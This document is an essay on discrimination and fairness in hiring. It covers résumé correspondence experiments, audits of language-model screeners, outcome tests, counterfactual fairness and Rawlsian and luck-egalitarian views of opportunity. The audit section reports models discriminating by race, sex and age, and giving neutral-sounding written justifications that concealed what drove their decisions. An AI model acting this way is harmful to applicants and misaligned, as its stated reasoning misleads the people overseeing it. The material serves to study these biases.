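The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They used birth records to find names that were much more common among one race, and dropped those that people in Chicago could not readily associate with a race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair.

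Applicants with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

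Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that neither of the main economic theories explained this pattern well. If employers were indulging a taste for discrimination, the gap should shrink as résumés improve, because they lose more by rejecting a better applicant. If they were using race to guess at unseen skills, good credentials should have reassured them most about Black applicants. One possible explanation is that busy employers stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. The experiment shows that employers discriminate but does not establish why.

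In a later experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points that varied widely between firms.

These experiments miss systemic discrimination because they give applicants equal records. Bohren and colleagues extended the method to two rounds of hiring by car-industry firms. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with white-sounding names and 13.2% of those with Black-sounding names got a callback. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%, so a study of experienced applicants alone would have reported a gap of only four points. But discrimination in the first round leaves fewer Black applicants with experience to list, and this systemic effect accounted for about half of the total discrimination in the second round. That estimate is less direct than the callback rates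 because it also relies on a survey of 107 hiring managers about how often a callback leads to a job.

In another experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for the same résumés under male and female names. Hiring managers assigned 21% higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the letters were the same, the gap was no longer significant.

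### Language models that screen résumés

Language models make correspondence experiments much cheaper, because a researcher can submit the same résumé thousands of times. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance candidates for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

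Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

Other audits have found different patterns because they used different tasks. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 110 résumés from IT workers. The models showed little bias in a simple task with an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then kept that instruction but added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.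 The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications.

Selectivity could matter because a small preference changes the decision only for applicants near the cutoff. In the agency example, the same one-point advantage produced a gap of 40 interviews at the bank and 30 at the retailer. An audit in which nearly every candidate passes can therefore miss a preference that would affect many people under a stricter standard.

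Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations instead of relying on instructions. They compared a model's average internal activity when it read about Black and white people, took the difference as a "direction" for race, and did the same for sex. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The method removes direct discrimination, but it cannot give applicants the experience they lack because an earlier employer was biased.

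Traits other than race and sex, such as age, also need checking. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. Each version chose between pairs of candidates 121,600 times. Post-training made models 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. It also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants who were consistently rejected across models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 21.7% in the worst-affected demographic group. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply to another firm, but this helps less if the other firms' models share the bias.

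In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. All five gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. However, the versions differed in more than names, since they described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés that described men and women identically, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

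The choice of cue also affects measurements of racial bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues for the same group across 14.8 million prompts. The cues changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

An employer therefore learns little from a general finding that a model favours one group, and needs to test the model with its own prompt, jobs and cutoff. A preference for Black or female names also does not prove that these applicants are better off overall. In the screening example, the doctors slightly favour Black patients when the files are identical, but not by enough to make up for the nurses' bias. A model's preference may likewise be too small to offset earlier discrimination.

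### Outcome tests

Researchers who study real decisions often have only an employer's records of whom it hired and how they performed. The outcome test, another of Becker's ideas, compares the success rates of the people selected from each group. If an employer demands more of applicants from group B, the people it hires from that group should perform better on average. Similarly, if police search drivers from group B on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often.

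This reasoning is sound for people at the cutoff, but the test compares averages. Suppose an employer can estimate each applicant's chance of success correctly, and receives these applications along with many weaker ones:

| Chance of success | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |

Suppose an employer hires only applicants with at least a 60% chance of succeeding, and this results in 50 hires from each group. Of those hired, 84% succeed in group A and 66% in group B. The outcome test would suggest that the employer holds group A to a higher standard, although the standard is the same for both groups.

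If the employer now lowers the standard to 50% for group A only, it hires ten more people from A, and A's success rate falls to 78%, still well above B's 66%. The test still indicates a bias against A, even though the employer is rejecting 30 people from B who are as good as the ten extra people it hired from A. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the averages depend on people far from the margin where the employer's standard makes a difference.

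Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) argued that police searches can avoid the problem. If drivers carry contraband less often when they expect more searches, the drivers whom police search may all end up equally likely to be carrying it, so the average searched driver is as likely to carry it as the marginal one. Job applicants have no similar reason to become equally qualified. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) instead studied people at the margin, using the near-random assignment of bail cases to strict and lenient judges to examine defendants whom only some judges would release.

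If a firm uses a computer model whose scores are calibrated within each group, it can check directly whether the lowest-scoring people it selects from each group have the same chance of success, as Einhorn and Bass's rule requires. Predictive parity is the outcome test stated as a fairness criterion, and it has the same weakness. Whether positive predictive values are equal does not show whether the firm used the same standard for both groups. Both checks also need a fair measure of success. If supervisors underrate good workers from B, a higher standard for B will be harder to detect.

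### Race as a cause

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, objected in 2019 to the common interpretation of correspondence experiments as showing that an employer would have called the same applicant back if she had been white. She argued that this interpretation treats race as something that can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. On her view, race is socially constituted, so being Black in the United States partly means occupying a social position that involves particular schools, neighbourhoods and treatment by others. If a researcher holds all of that fixed, little is left to vary except a name or a skin colour, but if it varies too, the two applicants are no longer otherwise equal. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling a practice discriminatory requires a moral judgement about how it treats people, given what their race means in that society, and that a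 measured causal effect cannot replace this judgement.

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to machine learning in 2020. Computer scientists often draw causal diagrams with an arrow from sex to, for example, a student's choice of subject. But if expectations about what women study are part of what makes sex a social category, the choice is not simply a separate effect of sex.

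Defenders of the experiments can reply that researchers only need to change the name an employer sees, not the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that their results strictly concern how racially distinctive names sound, and may not apply to Black applicants with less distinctive names. They also checked whether employers were reacting to social class. Among names of the same race and sex, those whose bearers had less educated mothers did not get fewer callbacks. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that employers respond to a signal of race.

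This reply is a convincing defence of the experiment, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers must still decide which responses to the signal count as racial. If employers assume that someone called Lakisha is poor, one researcher may attribute the effect of that assumption to class and subtract it, while another may count it as part of how employers treat Black people. Keita and colleagues faced a similar choice when they separated the effect of a male name from that of the word "decisive".

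### Counterfactual fairness

The dispute matters more for counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model satisfies it if each person would have had the same chance of selection had they belonged to the other group. For someone in group a with features x,

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, A = a),

where D(b) is the decision the model would have made if the person had belonged to b. To apply the criterion, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects people's features. The analyst infers the background traits that group membership does not affect, changes the group, works out how the person's other features would have changed, and runs the model again.

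A correspondence experiment changes the name on a résumé and keeps the rest the same. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever group membership has caused. The bank in the agency example would pass a correspondence experiment because it treats equal ratings equally. It would fail counterfactual fairness because a person from B with a skill of 7 would have been rated 8 and interviewed if they had belonged to A. A decision based on true skill would satisfy counterfactual fairness only if group membership had no effect on skill. If B's schools were worse, the analyst would also have to estimate how skilled the person would have become at A's schools.

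Data alone cannot settle such questions, since different causal stories can fit the same statistics. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu make the stronger objection that if schooling and neighbourhood are part of what race is, there may be no definite answer to what the same person would have been like with another race. The reply about signals does not answer this objection, because the criterion changes a person's history as well as their name.

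Analysts can keep much of the idea by changing something more specific than race, as Suk and Lyu do for test questions. In the agency example, analysts can ask what rating a person from B would have received under the rule the agency used for A. Bohren and colleagues do much the same when they measure systemic discrimination by applying one group's decision rule to the other. This approach doesn't require assuming what the person would have been like with a different race, but someone must still decide which earlier rules to examine and how far back to go.

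## Equality of opportunity

Philosophers who write about equality of opportunity also disagree mainly about how far back to go. They agree that morally arbitrary facts, such as race or social background, should not affect people's access to desirable positions, and *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) defines the ideal in roughly this way. But an employer can ignore applicants' backgrounds and still prefer the one whose parents could afford a better school. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) report that the economist John Roemer traces such disputes to different views of "when the competition starts".

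### Formal, Rawlsian and luck-egalitarian readings

On the formal reading, the competition starts when people apply. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) uses the older phrase "careers open to talents" to mean that everyone has at least the same legal right of access to all advantaged positions. Later writers usually add that selectors must judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, equate the formal reading with deleting group membership from a model's data. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, think it also requires tests to be equally accurate for every group, because a test that underrates poor applicants does not measure their qualifications alone.

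A formally fair contest can still favor people who had a better start. Arif Khan and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which any child may compete to become a warrior but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The result of one contest can also affect later ones. Someone who gets a job gains experience that helps in the next application, while a borrower with a poor credit record pays more for a loan, which makes default and an even worse record more likely. Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, uses the term "discrimination laundering" for cases where earlier discrimination comes to look like a difference in qualifications. For example, if a bank gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotion, men will tend to appear better qualified and win a later contest for a senior post.

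Rawls's own principle, fair equality of opportunity, holds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success", whatever class they are born into. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list two institutional requirements: equal opportunities for education and limits on large accumulations of wealth. Employers may still choose the best-qualified applicant, but everyone must have had a fair chance to become that applicant. According to the philosopher Gomberg, the principle seems to imply abolishing all advantages associated with class.

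Luck egalitarians think that Rawls does not go far enough. As Binns (2018) explains in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, they accept inequalities that result from people's free choices and informed gambles, but want to correct those that result from brute luck. They differ from Rawls most clearly on talent, since nobody chooses to be born with it. Binns applies the idea to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants. Although COMPAS did not use race, it used facts that defendants had not chosen, such as belonging to a family or neighbourhood with a lot of crime. A luck egalitarian would object to those features even if they did not correlate with race.

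It is difficult to use choice to decide which inequalities are fair. Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism would deny compensation to people who give up paid work to look after dependants, because they chose to do so. Binns adds that someone might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and perhaps should not get a higher risk score as a result. A model's data rarely contain enough information about someone's life to separate such choices from bad luck.

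### Effort as a rank

Economists turned these ideas into formulas by dividing the influences on a person's life into two. Circumstance, c, covers everything for which people are not accountable. Effort, e, covers everything for which they are, which may include talent, so the word is broader than in ordinary use. A policy gives each person some utility, u, meaning a level of benefit. Let F(u | c, e) be the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose utility is at most u. The formula that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian requires, for any two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort,

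F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e).

This assumes that one can compare amounts of effort directly. Roemer objected that circumstances affect effort too. A child whose school offers no advanced classes will probably study less than a child whose school does, and is not to blame for the difference. He therefore proposed measuring effort by a person's rank among people with the same circumstances. If π is that rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the luck-egalitarian formula is

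F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π).

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating sex as circumstance and years of education as effort.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank among own sex | Equal under the Rawlsian formula | Equal under the luck-egalitarian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st | Bob | Ben |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd | Nobody | Bob |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd | Alice | Anna |
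| Ben | 7 | 1st | Nobody | Alice |

Under the Rawlsian formula, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. Under the luck-egalitarian formula, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice even though he has the same education.

In this example, the first formula seems less demanding than Rawls's principle. Rawls wanted equal prospects for people with equal talent and motivation, and years of education measure neither. If women face more obstacles to staying in education, Alice's five years may reflect more talent or determination than Bob's. Treating them as equals is then closer to the formal reading of equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues state that effort in this formula must not depend on circumstance, but few qualifications employers can observe meet that condition.

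Roemer's approach leads to independence, meaning equal selection rates across groups, when the benefit is being selected. Ranks are distributed the same way from 0 to 1 in every group, so if people with the same rank have the same chance of selection, the groups' overall selection rates are equal. The approach also resembles race-norming, which is illegal for employment tests in the United States.

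Arif Khan and colleagues see an advantage in ranking people within groups, because nobody has to divide a person's achievements into effort and luck. They describe a talented child in a circus family who practises more because her parents encourage her. Her skill is due to both family and effort, and no one can say how much to each. But an employer cannot tell from ranks within groups whether the best applicant from one group would do the job as well as the best from another. Using them also means treating all differences between groups as circumstance and all differences within a group as effort. If the only groups are men and women, a rich woman will usually outrank an equally determined poor one.

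### From opportunity to fairness criteria

Heidari and colleagues used the two formulas to give existing fairness criteria a moral interpretation. They define effort-based utility as what a person should receive given only the things for which they are accountable, and actual utility as what they do receive. The difference is the person's advantage:

advantage = actual utility − effort-based utility.

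A model inevitably makes mistakes, which give some people more than they should get and others less. Equality of opportunity requires equally deserving people to have the same prospect of gaining or losing from these mistakes, whatever their group. Each criterion follows from a different choice of the two utilities.

| Criterion | Actual utility | Effort-based utility | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
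| Independence | Decision D | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Separation | Decision D | True label Y | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | Size of the error, (D − Y)² | Zero for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values (sufficiency) | True label Y | Decision D | Luck-egalitarian |

For separation, the advantage is D − Y. A qualified applicant has an advantage of −1 if rejected and 0 if selected. An unqualified applicant has an advantage of 1 if selected and 0 if rejected. The Rawlsian formula requires these advantages to be equally common in both groups among people with the same Y, so the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the hiring example, 20% of qualified applicants in each group are rejected and 20% of unqualified applicants in each group are selected, so the screen meets the requirement.

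If everyone has the same effort-based utility, the formula requires equal selection rates because there is nothing left to condition on. On this account, equal accuracy is a poor criterion because it treats helpful and harmful errors alike. For example, a model that overpaid men by £5,000 and underpaid women by £5,000 would satisfy it.

Equal predictive values need stranger assumptions, namely that the decision itself reflects what people deserve and that the benefit lies in the true outcome. Heidari and colleagues defend the first assumption with the example of drunk driving, which the law punishes according to the risk drivers take, whether or not they cause an accident. To show that both assumptions can hold together, they describe an online course whose students must wait a year if they fail an oral exam. A model predicts from each student's study habits whether they would pass. The benefit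 is passing the exam and the prediction reflects how the student has worked, so a prediction of success should be equally reliable for students of every race. Job applicants, however, benefit from being selected, so the example gives little reason to think that luck egalitarians should favour equal predictive values in hiring.

The derivation is also weaker than the one for separation. The proof treats all selected people as having the same rank, and all rejected people likewise. But the firm selects the top 56% of group A and the top 38% of group B, so it selects someone in the middle of A and rejects someone in the middle of B, even though the two have equal rank on Roemer's definition. The equivalence holds strictly only if selection rates are equal, which is compatible with sufficiency only if base rates are also equal.

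Separation and equal predictive values conflict, but Heidari and colleagues conclude that in most settings there is no moral reason to want both. Requiring separation makes sense if people with the same true label are equally deserving, and requiring equal predictive values makes sense if people with the same prediction are. In most settings, at most one of these assumptions is plausible.

Heidari and colleagues also proposed their own measure and tested it on data about 1,994 US communities. Their model predicted rates of violent crime, rescaled so that higher numbers meant less crime. Since no single model is usually best for people at every rank, they followed one of Roemer's suggestions and maximised the average utility of the worse-off group, subject to a limit on prediction error. For comparison, they trained a model with an existing method that keeps average over- and underprediction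 similar in the two groups. This method soon brought the differences between the groups to zero but left the worse-off group with much lower utility. They concluded that the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating" effects on a disadvantaged group.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The paper uses utilities invented for illustration, as it states, and judges both methods by the quantity that only its own method was designed to maximise. If y is the true rescaled rate and ŷ the prediction, the utility of a mostly white neighbourhood was 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ, and that of a mostly non-white one was 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y. When y and ŷ are both 0.5, the white neighbourhood's utility is 0.875 and the other's is 2.25. With accurate predictions, the white neighbourhoods are always the worse-off group, which is not what a reader would expect from a study of disadvantage. Averaging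 over all ranks also removes effort from the calculation, so the new measure no longer compares equally deserving people.

### Narrow, middle and broad views

Barocas and colleagues organise the subject by asking who should act and who should pay.

| View | Aim | Where to act | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar chances for people who are similarly qualified now | The decision | Nobody, since better criteria also help the decision maker |
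| Middle | Discount differences in qualifications that past injustice caused | The decision, especially at critical points in life | The decision maker, who may pass it on to applicants |
| Broad | Equal chances to develop for people with equal ability and ambition | Schools and other basic institutions, continuously | Taxpayers |

The narrow view has little content until someone decides which people count as similar. An employer who wanted workers willing to accept low pay could satisfy it by treating applicants the same if they would accept the same pay. The middle view can demand too much, because it is unclear how far a decision should correct for injustice. It could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, because they could have repaid it in a more just world. The broad view is Rawls's, and it concerns the design of society more than any particular decision.

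Barocas and colleagues match calibration to the narrow view and, more tentatively, independence to the broad view. Independence ignores differences in ability and ambition between individuals, but they suggest that these may cancel out between large groups. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, reports that Barocas and colleagues match equal error rates to the middle view, because unequal error rates indicate the extra burden on a disadvantaged group. Kong objects that all three views concern the distribution of benefits and so overlook whether people relate to one another as equals.

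These matches differ from those of Heidari and colleagues, who treat sufficiency as luck-egalitarian and separation as Rawlsian. Here, calibration, which is closely related to sufficiency, belongs to the least demanding view, and separation is a compromise. A criterion's philosophical label is therefore weak evidence for using it. The assumptions behind the match matter more, and whether they hold can depend on the decision.

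Arif Khan and colleagues place decisions on a spectrum from formal to substantive equality of opportunity. Formal contests are backward-looking and reward the qualifications people already have, while substantive ones are forward-looking and give people chances to develop qualifications for later contests. A king who wants to know whether anyone can outrun him needs only a formally fair race. A law firm might combine the two approaches by requiring applicants to be certified paralegals, choosing among them by lottery and training those it hires. On this account, the impossibility results are unsurprising, because criteria that reward existing qualifications and criteria that help people develop new ones have different aims.

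This explains why an accurate measure of present qualifications can conflict with equal selection rates, but it does not explain every conflict. Arif Khan and colleagues list both independence and separation as translations of Rawls's principle, yet no useful screen can satisfy both when base rates differ. They note that both translations assume talent and motivation to be equally distributed between groups. If the true label recorded only talent and motivation, base rates would be equal and the conflict would disappear, but it persists because labels also record other things.

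### The argument for separation

The Rawlsian derivation of separation amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Equally deserving people should have equal prospects, whatever their group.
2. The true label records what people deserve.
3. The single decision is where this requirement applies.

If all three are true, qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group, and so should unqualified people.

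Many people find the premise about desert appealing, but Rawls does not hold it. His formula lets talent affect who gets a position, yet he writes that nobody deserves their natural endowments any more than their starting place in society. He justifies rewarding talent on the grounds that it can benefit everyone, including the worst off. A luck egalitarian would accept a premise about desert but deny that talent makes people more deserving. The premise also concerns individuals, while separation only compares group averages. A screen with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups may give one qualified person a 95% chance of passing and another, from the same group, a 60% chance.

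A label such as job performance also does not measure desert in the ordinary sense. Barocas and colleagues distinguish merit, which is how far someone would advance an institution's goals, from desert, which depends on what that person has done to earn the position. An employer may expect a woman who plans to have children to take more leave than other applicants. If she has prepared for the job as well as they have, she deserves it as much, even if a label based on uninterrupted service would count her as less qualified.

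Unequal schooling makes the premise about labels even harder to accept. Suppose 60 people in each group of 100 have the talent and motivation to do a job well if properly taught, but group B's schools don't properly teach half of its 60. Then 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, the same base rates as in the hiring example. Suppose also that the firm's screen again passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

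| Applicants | Group A | Selected from A | Group B | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talented and well taught (qualified) | 60 | 48 | 30 | 24 |
| Talented but badly taught (unqualified) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Others (unqualified) | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |

The screen satisfies separation exactly, but it passes 80% of the talented people in A and only 50% of those in B, so it violates Rawls's principle. Better records of job performance would not help, because the labels are accurate and the 30 badly taught people in B cannot do the job yet.

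Heidari and colleagues accept that labels can reflect past injustice, and they recommend separation only after someone has checked the moral assumption behind it. A defender can add that this assumption is more plausible in some contests than in others. Barocas and colleagues suggest that people well into their careers may have had a fair chance to show their ability, so an employer filling a senior post could reasonably take their records at face value. That would not hold for the women at the bank who had smaller portfolios. Arif Khan and colleagues forcefully put the employer's practical reply that a workplace needs people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. This is a good practical reason for a firm to use labels of actual performance, but it does not show that the labels record what people deserve.

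The third premise conflicts most directly with Rawls's text. His principles apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements. He states that they do not cover how particular goods are allotted to known individuals, and warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to the design of society. Choosing between job applicants looks much more like this kind of allotment. Fair opportunity is also only one part of his theory and ranks below the basic liberties. Arif Khan and colleagues imagine a hiring model that infers disability from applicants' social media. People might stop joining disability groups or posting about disability, and the model could then be unjust even if it met a fairness criterion.

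One reply is that some algorithms have become part of the basic structure. Kong describes machine learning systems as a key institution of contemporary society, and a single vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of jobs. The reply is persuasive for software used that widely, but it changes what one should measure. Rawls's principle compares people's prospects over a lifetime, so one would need to measure how the software, schools, universities and other employers together affect those prospects, which equal error rates at one stage do not show.

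Another reply is to drop the appeal to Rawls and keep the premise as a principle for individual decisions. Many people think that a firm wrongs qualified applicants from one group if it overlooks them more often than qualified applicants from another. That view is reasonable, but its defenders must justify it without relying on Rawls's theory.

### Modelling the path from birth to position

Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, tried to apply Rawls's principle to the whole path instead. Their system uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each one given those that influence it. In their main example, talent and family background influence test scores, scores and background influence admission to a good college, and college and background influence whether someone gets a good job. Rawls's principle holds if

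job ⊥ background | talent.

This criterion has the same form as separation, with talent in place of the true label. The user chooses one stage to change, such as college admissions, and the system solves linear equations to find the probabilities that would make the final outcome fair.

A small invented case shows the method. Suppose that a rich applicant's chance of a good job is 80% with college and 40% without it, and that a poor applicant's is 70% and 30%. If half of talented rich people go to college, 60% of them get good jobs. For talented poor people to do as well, 75% of them must go. If a quarter of less talented rich people go, 50% get good jobs, and half of the less talented poor must go to match them. The college sees only test results, which 60% of the talented poor and 20% of the less talented poor pass. Let x and y be its admission rates for poor applicants who pass and fail.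 Then

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.75 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.5.

The solution is x = 1 and y = 0.375, so the college must admit every poor applicant who passes and three-eighths of those who fail. If employers' preference for rich applicants were ten points stronger, no admissions policy would work, because all talented poor people would have to go to college. The college cannot identify them, so it would have to admit every poor applicant, and the less talented poor would then do better than the less talented rich.

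When the system cannot close a gap completely, it finds the closest possible solution. In an invented example about elections, good leaders had a 74% chance of winning if they came from a political family and a 42% chance if they did not. Changing only who received campaign funding made these chances 68% and 63%. Closing the gap completely would have required seven of the eight funding probabilities to exceed 1, which is impossible.

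Liu and colleagues also used real records of students in India. They used early test scores as a measure of talent and chose internships as the stage to adjust. Among students with high scores, 62% of men and 34% of women had earned a good salary. After the adjustment, the figure was 48% for both. These figures come from a model, not an experiment, and assume that giving someone an internship would raise their pay by as much as the records suggest.

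The approach addresses two of the objections to the argument for separation by replacing the label with talent and evaluating the path as a whole. It also leaves employers free to hire the best-qualified applicants, because the correction comes before hiring. However, it requires someone to measure talent. Liu and colleagues admit that nobody can observe talent directly and that early test scores already reflect a child's home life. If a test underrates talented girls, equal outcomes for boys and girls with the same score will still leave those girls worse off than equally talented boys. Liu and colleagues therefore present the system as a tool for experts comparing possible policies, not as a way for any user to make decisions from any dataset.

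### University admission

University admission is the hardest case for all these views because a place is both a reward for past work and a chance to develop. Liu and colleagues treat a place as preparation for the competition, since it is not one of the well-paid positions Rawls had in mind. But an applicant who has spent years working for a place may see it as a prize. Arif Khan and colleagues lean towards the forward-looking approach for admissions. They point out that universities aim to pick students with potential and that students share the cost of developing it, whereas an employer bears the full cost of training.

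Suppose that 100 pupils from each of two schools apply for 20 university places. Admission test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 at both schools, but the average is 1,200 at the well-funded school and 1,000 at the poor one. With a single cutoff of about 1,333, the university admits 19 pupils from the well-funded school and one from the poor school. If it instead admits the top tenth of applicants from each school, it takes ten from each, with cutoffs of about 1,392 and 1,192. It then accepts a pupil from the poor school who scored 1,200 and rejects one from the well-funded school who scored 1,350.

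Texas has a rule of this kind, which guarantees a place at a state-funded university to everyone who graduates in the top 10% of their high school class. The rule applies Roemer's method, with the school as the circumstance. It avoids ranking pupils by race, but a school is an imperfect measure of disadvantage. Some pupils at poor schools have wealthy parents, and a family can move to a district where the competition is weaker. Roemer wanted circumstances to be defined by features that people cannot manipulate.

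Separation gives the university little help in choosing between these policies, because whether a policy satisfies it depends on how "qualified" is defined. Barocas and colleagues note that students from poorer backgrounds may have lower grades throughout university and still do as well as their classmates at work. If "qualified" means getting good first-year grades, few applicants from the poor school may qualify, and a screen that admits one of them could satisfy separation. If it means succeeding in a career, many more may qualify, and the same screen would reject nearly all of them. Predictions of first-year grades are easier to check, since the university has to wait only a year, but that is not a moral reason to prefer them.

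The rejected pupil with 1,350 has a real complaint. They did nothing to cause the poor school's problems but bear part of the burden of correcting them. The university can reduce that burden by creating places. It can also offer summer teaching, introductory courses that assume less knowledge, and grants so that poorer students don't have to take jobs, all of which would make the policy more likely to succeed. Better funding for the poor school would deal with the cause and spread the burden among taxpayers, but it would come too late for this year's applicants.

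## Priority to the worst off, need and desert

Equality of opportunity governs who gets a place or a job, but not how much better off those who get one may be than those who don't. If talented children from every background had the same chance of a well-paid career, people with few marketable talents could still end up poor. Rawls proposed the difference principle to address this problem, and computer scientists have used it as an alternative to equal error rates.

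### The difference principle and the original position

Rawls's first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote. His second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. The second condition, called the difference principle, ranks below both the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a society may not restrict liberties or close off careers to raise the incomes of the poor.

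Rawls's difference principle compares economic systems by people's lifetime shares of "primary goods", such as income, wealth and opportunities, which are useful whatever someone wants from life. Suppose one system gives everyone a share worth 20. A second gives the worse-off half of the population 30 and the better-off half 60, and a third gives the two halves 28 and 120. Rawls would choose the second because the worse-off half gets the most under it. Otsuka (2025) stresses in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls takes equal division as his benchmark. Moving from the first system to the second benefits everyone, but moving from the second to the third benefits the better-off half at the expense of the worse-off half.

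The "least advantaged" in Rawls's difference principle are a group, not the single worst-off person. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls meant the principle to give priority to the total or average benefits of that group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* states that the principle is not an adequate guide to compensation or care for people with serious disabilities.

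Rawls argued for his principles with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they do not know their own status, race, gender, assets, abilities or education, so they cannot favour themselves. Rawls thought they would use the maximin rule, choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome.

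The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would maximise the average instead. Someone with an equal chance of being in either half can expect 45 from the second system and 74 from the third. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities and are staking their whole lives on one choice. This reply is stronger when the worst outcome is destitution than when it is 28 rather than 30. More recently, Johan Gustafsson has argued that people behind the veil would reject the difference principle. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that his models treat a group's choice like an individual's in a way that presupposes utilitarianism.

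### Experiments behind the veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant to follow. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group with three bots, which most participants believed were human. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

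The table gives the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil, divided by the odds without it.

| Study | What was distinctive | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the task | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Same task, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
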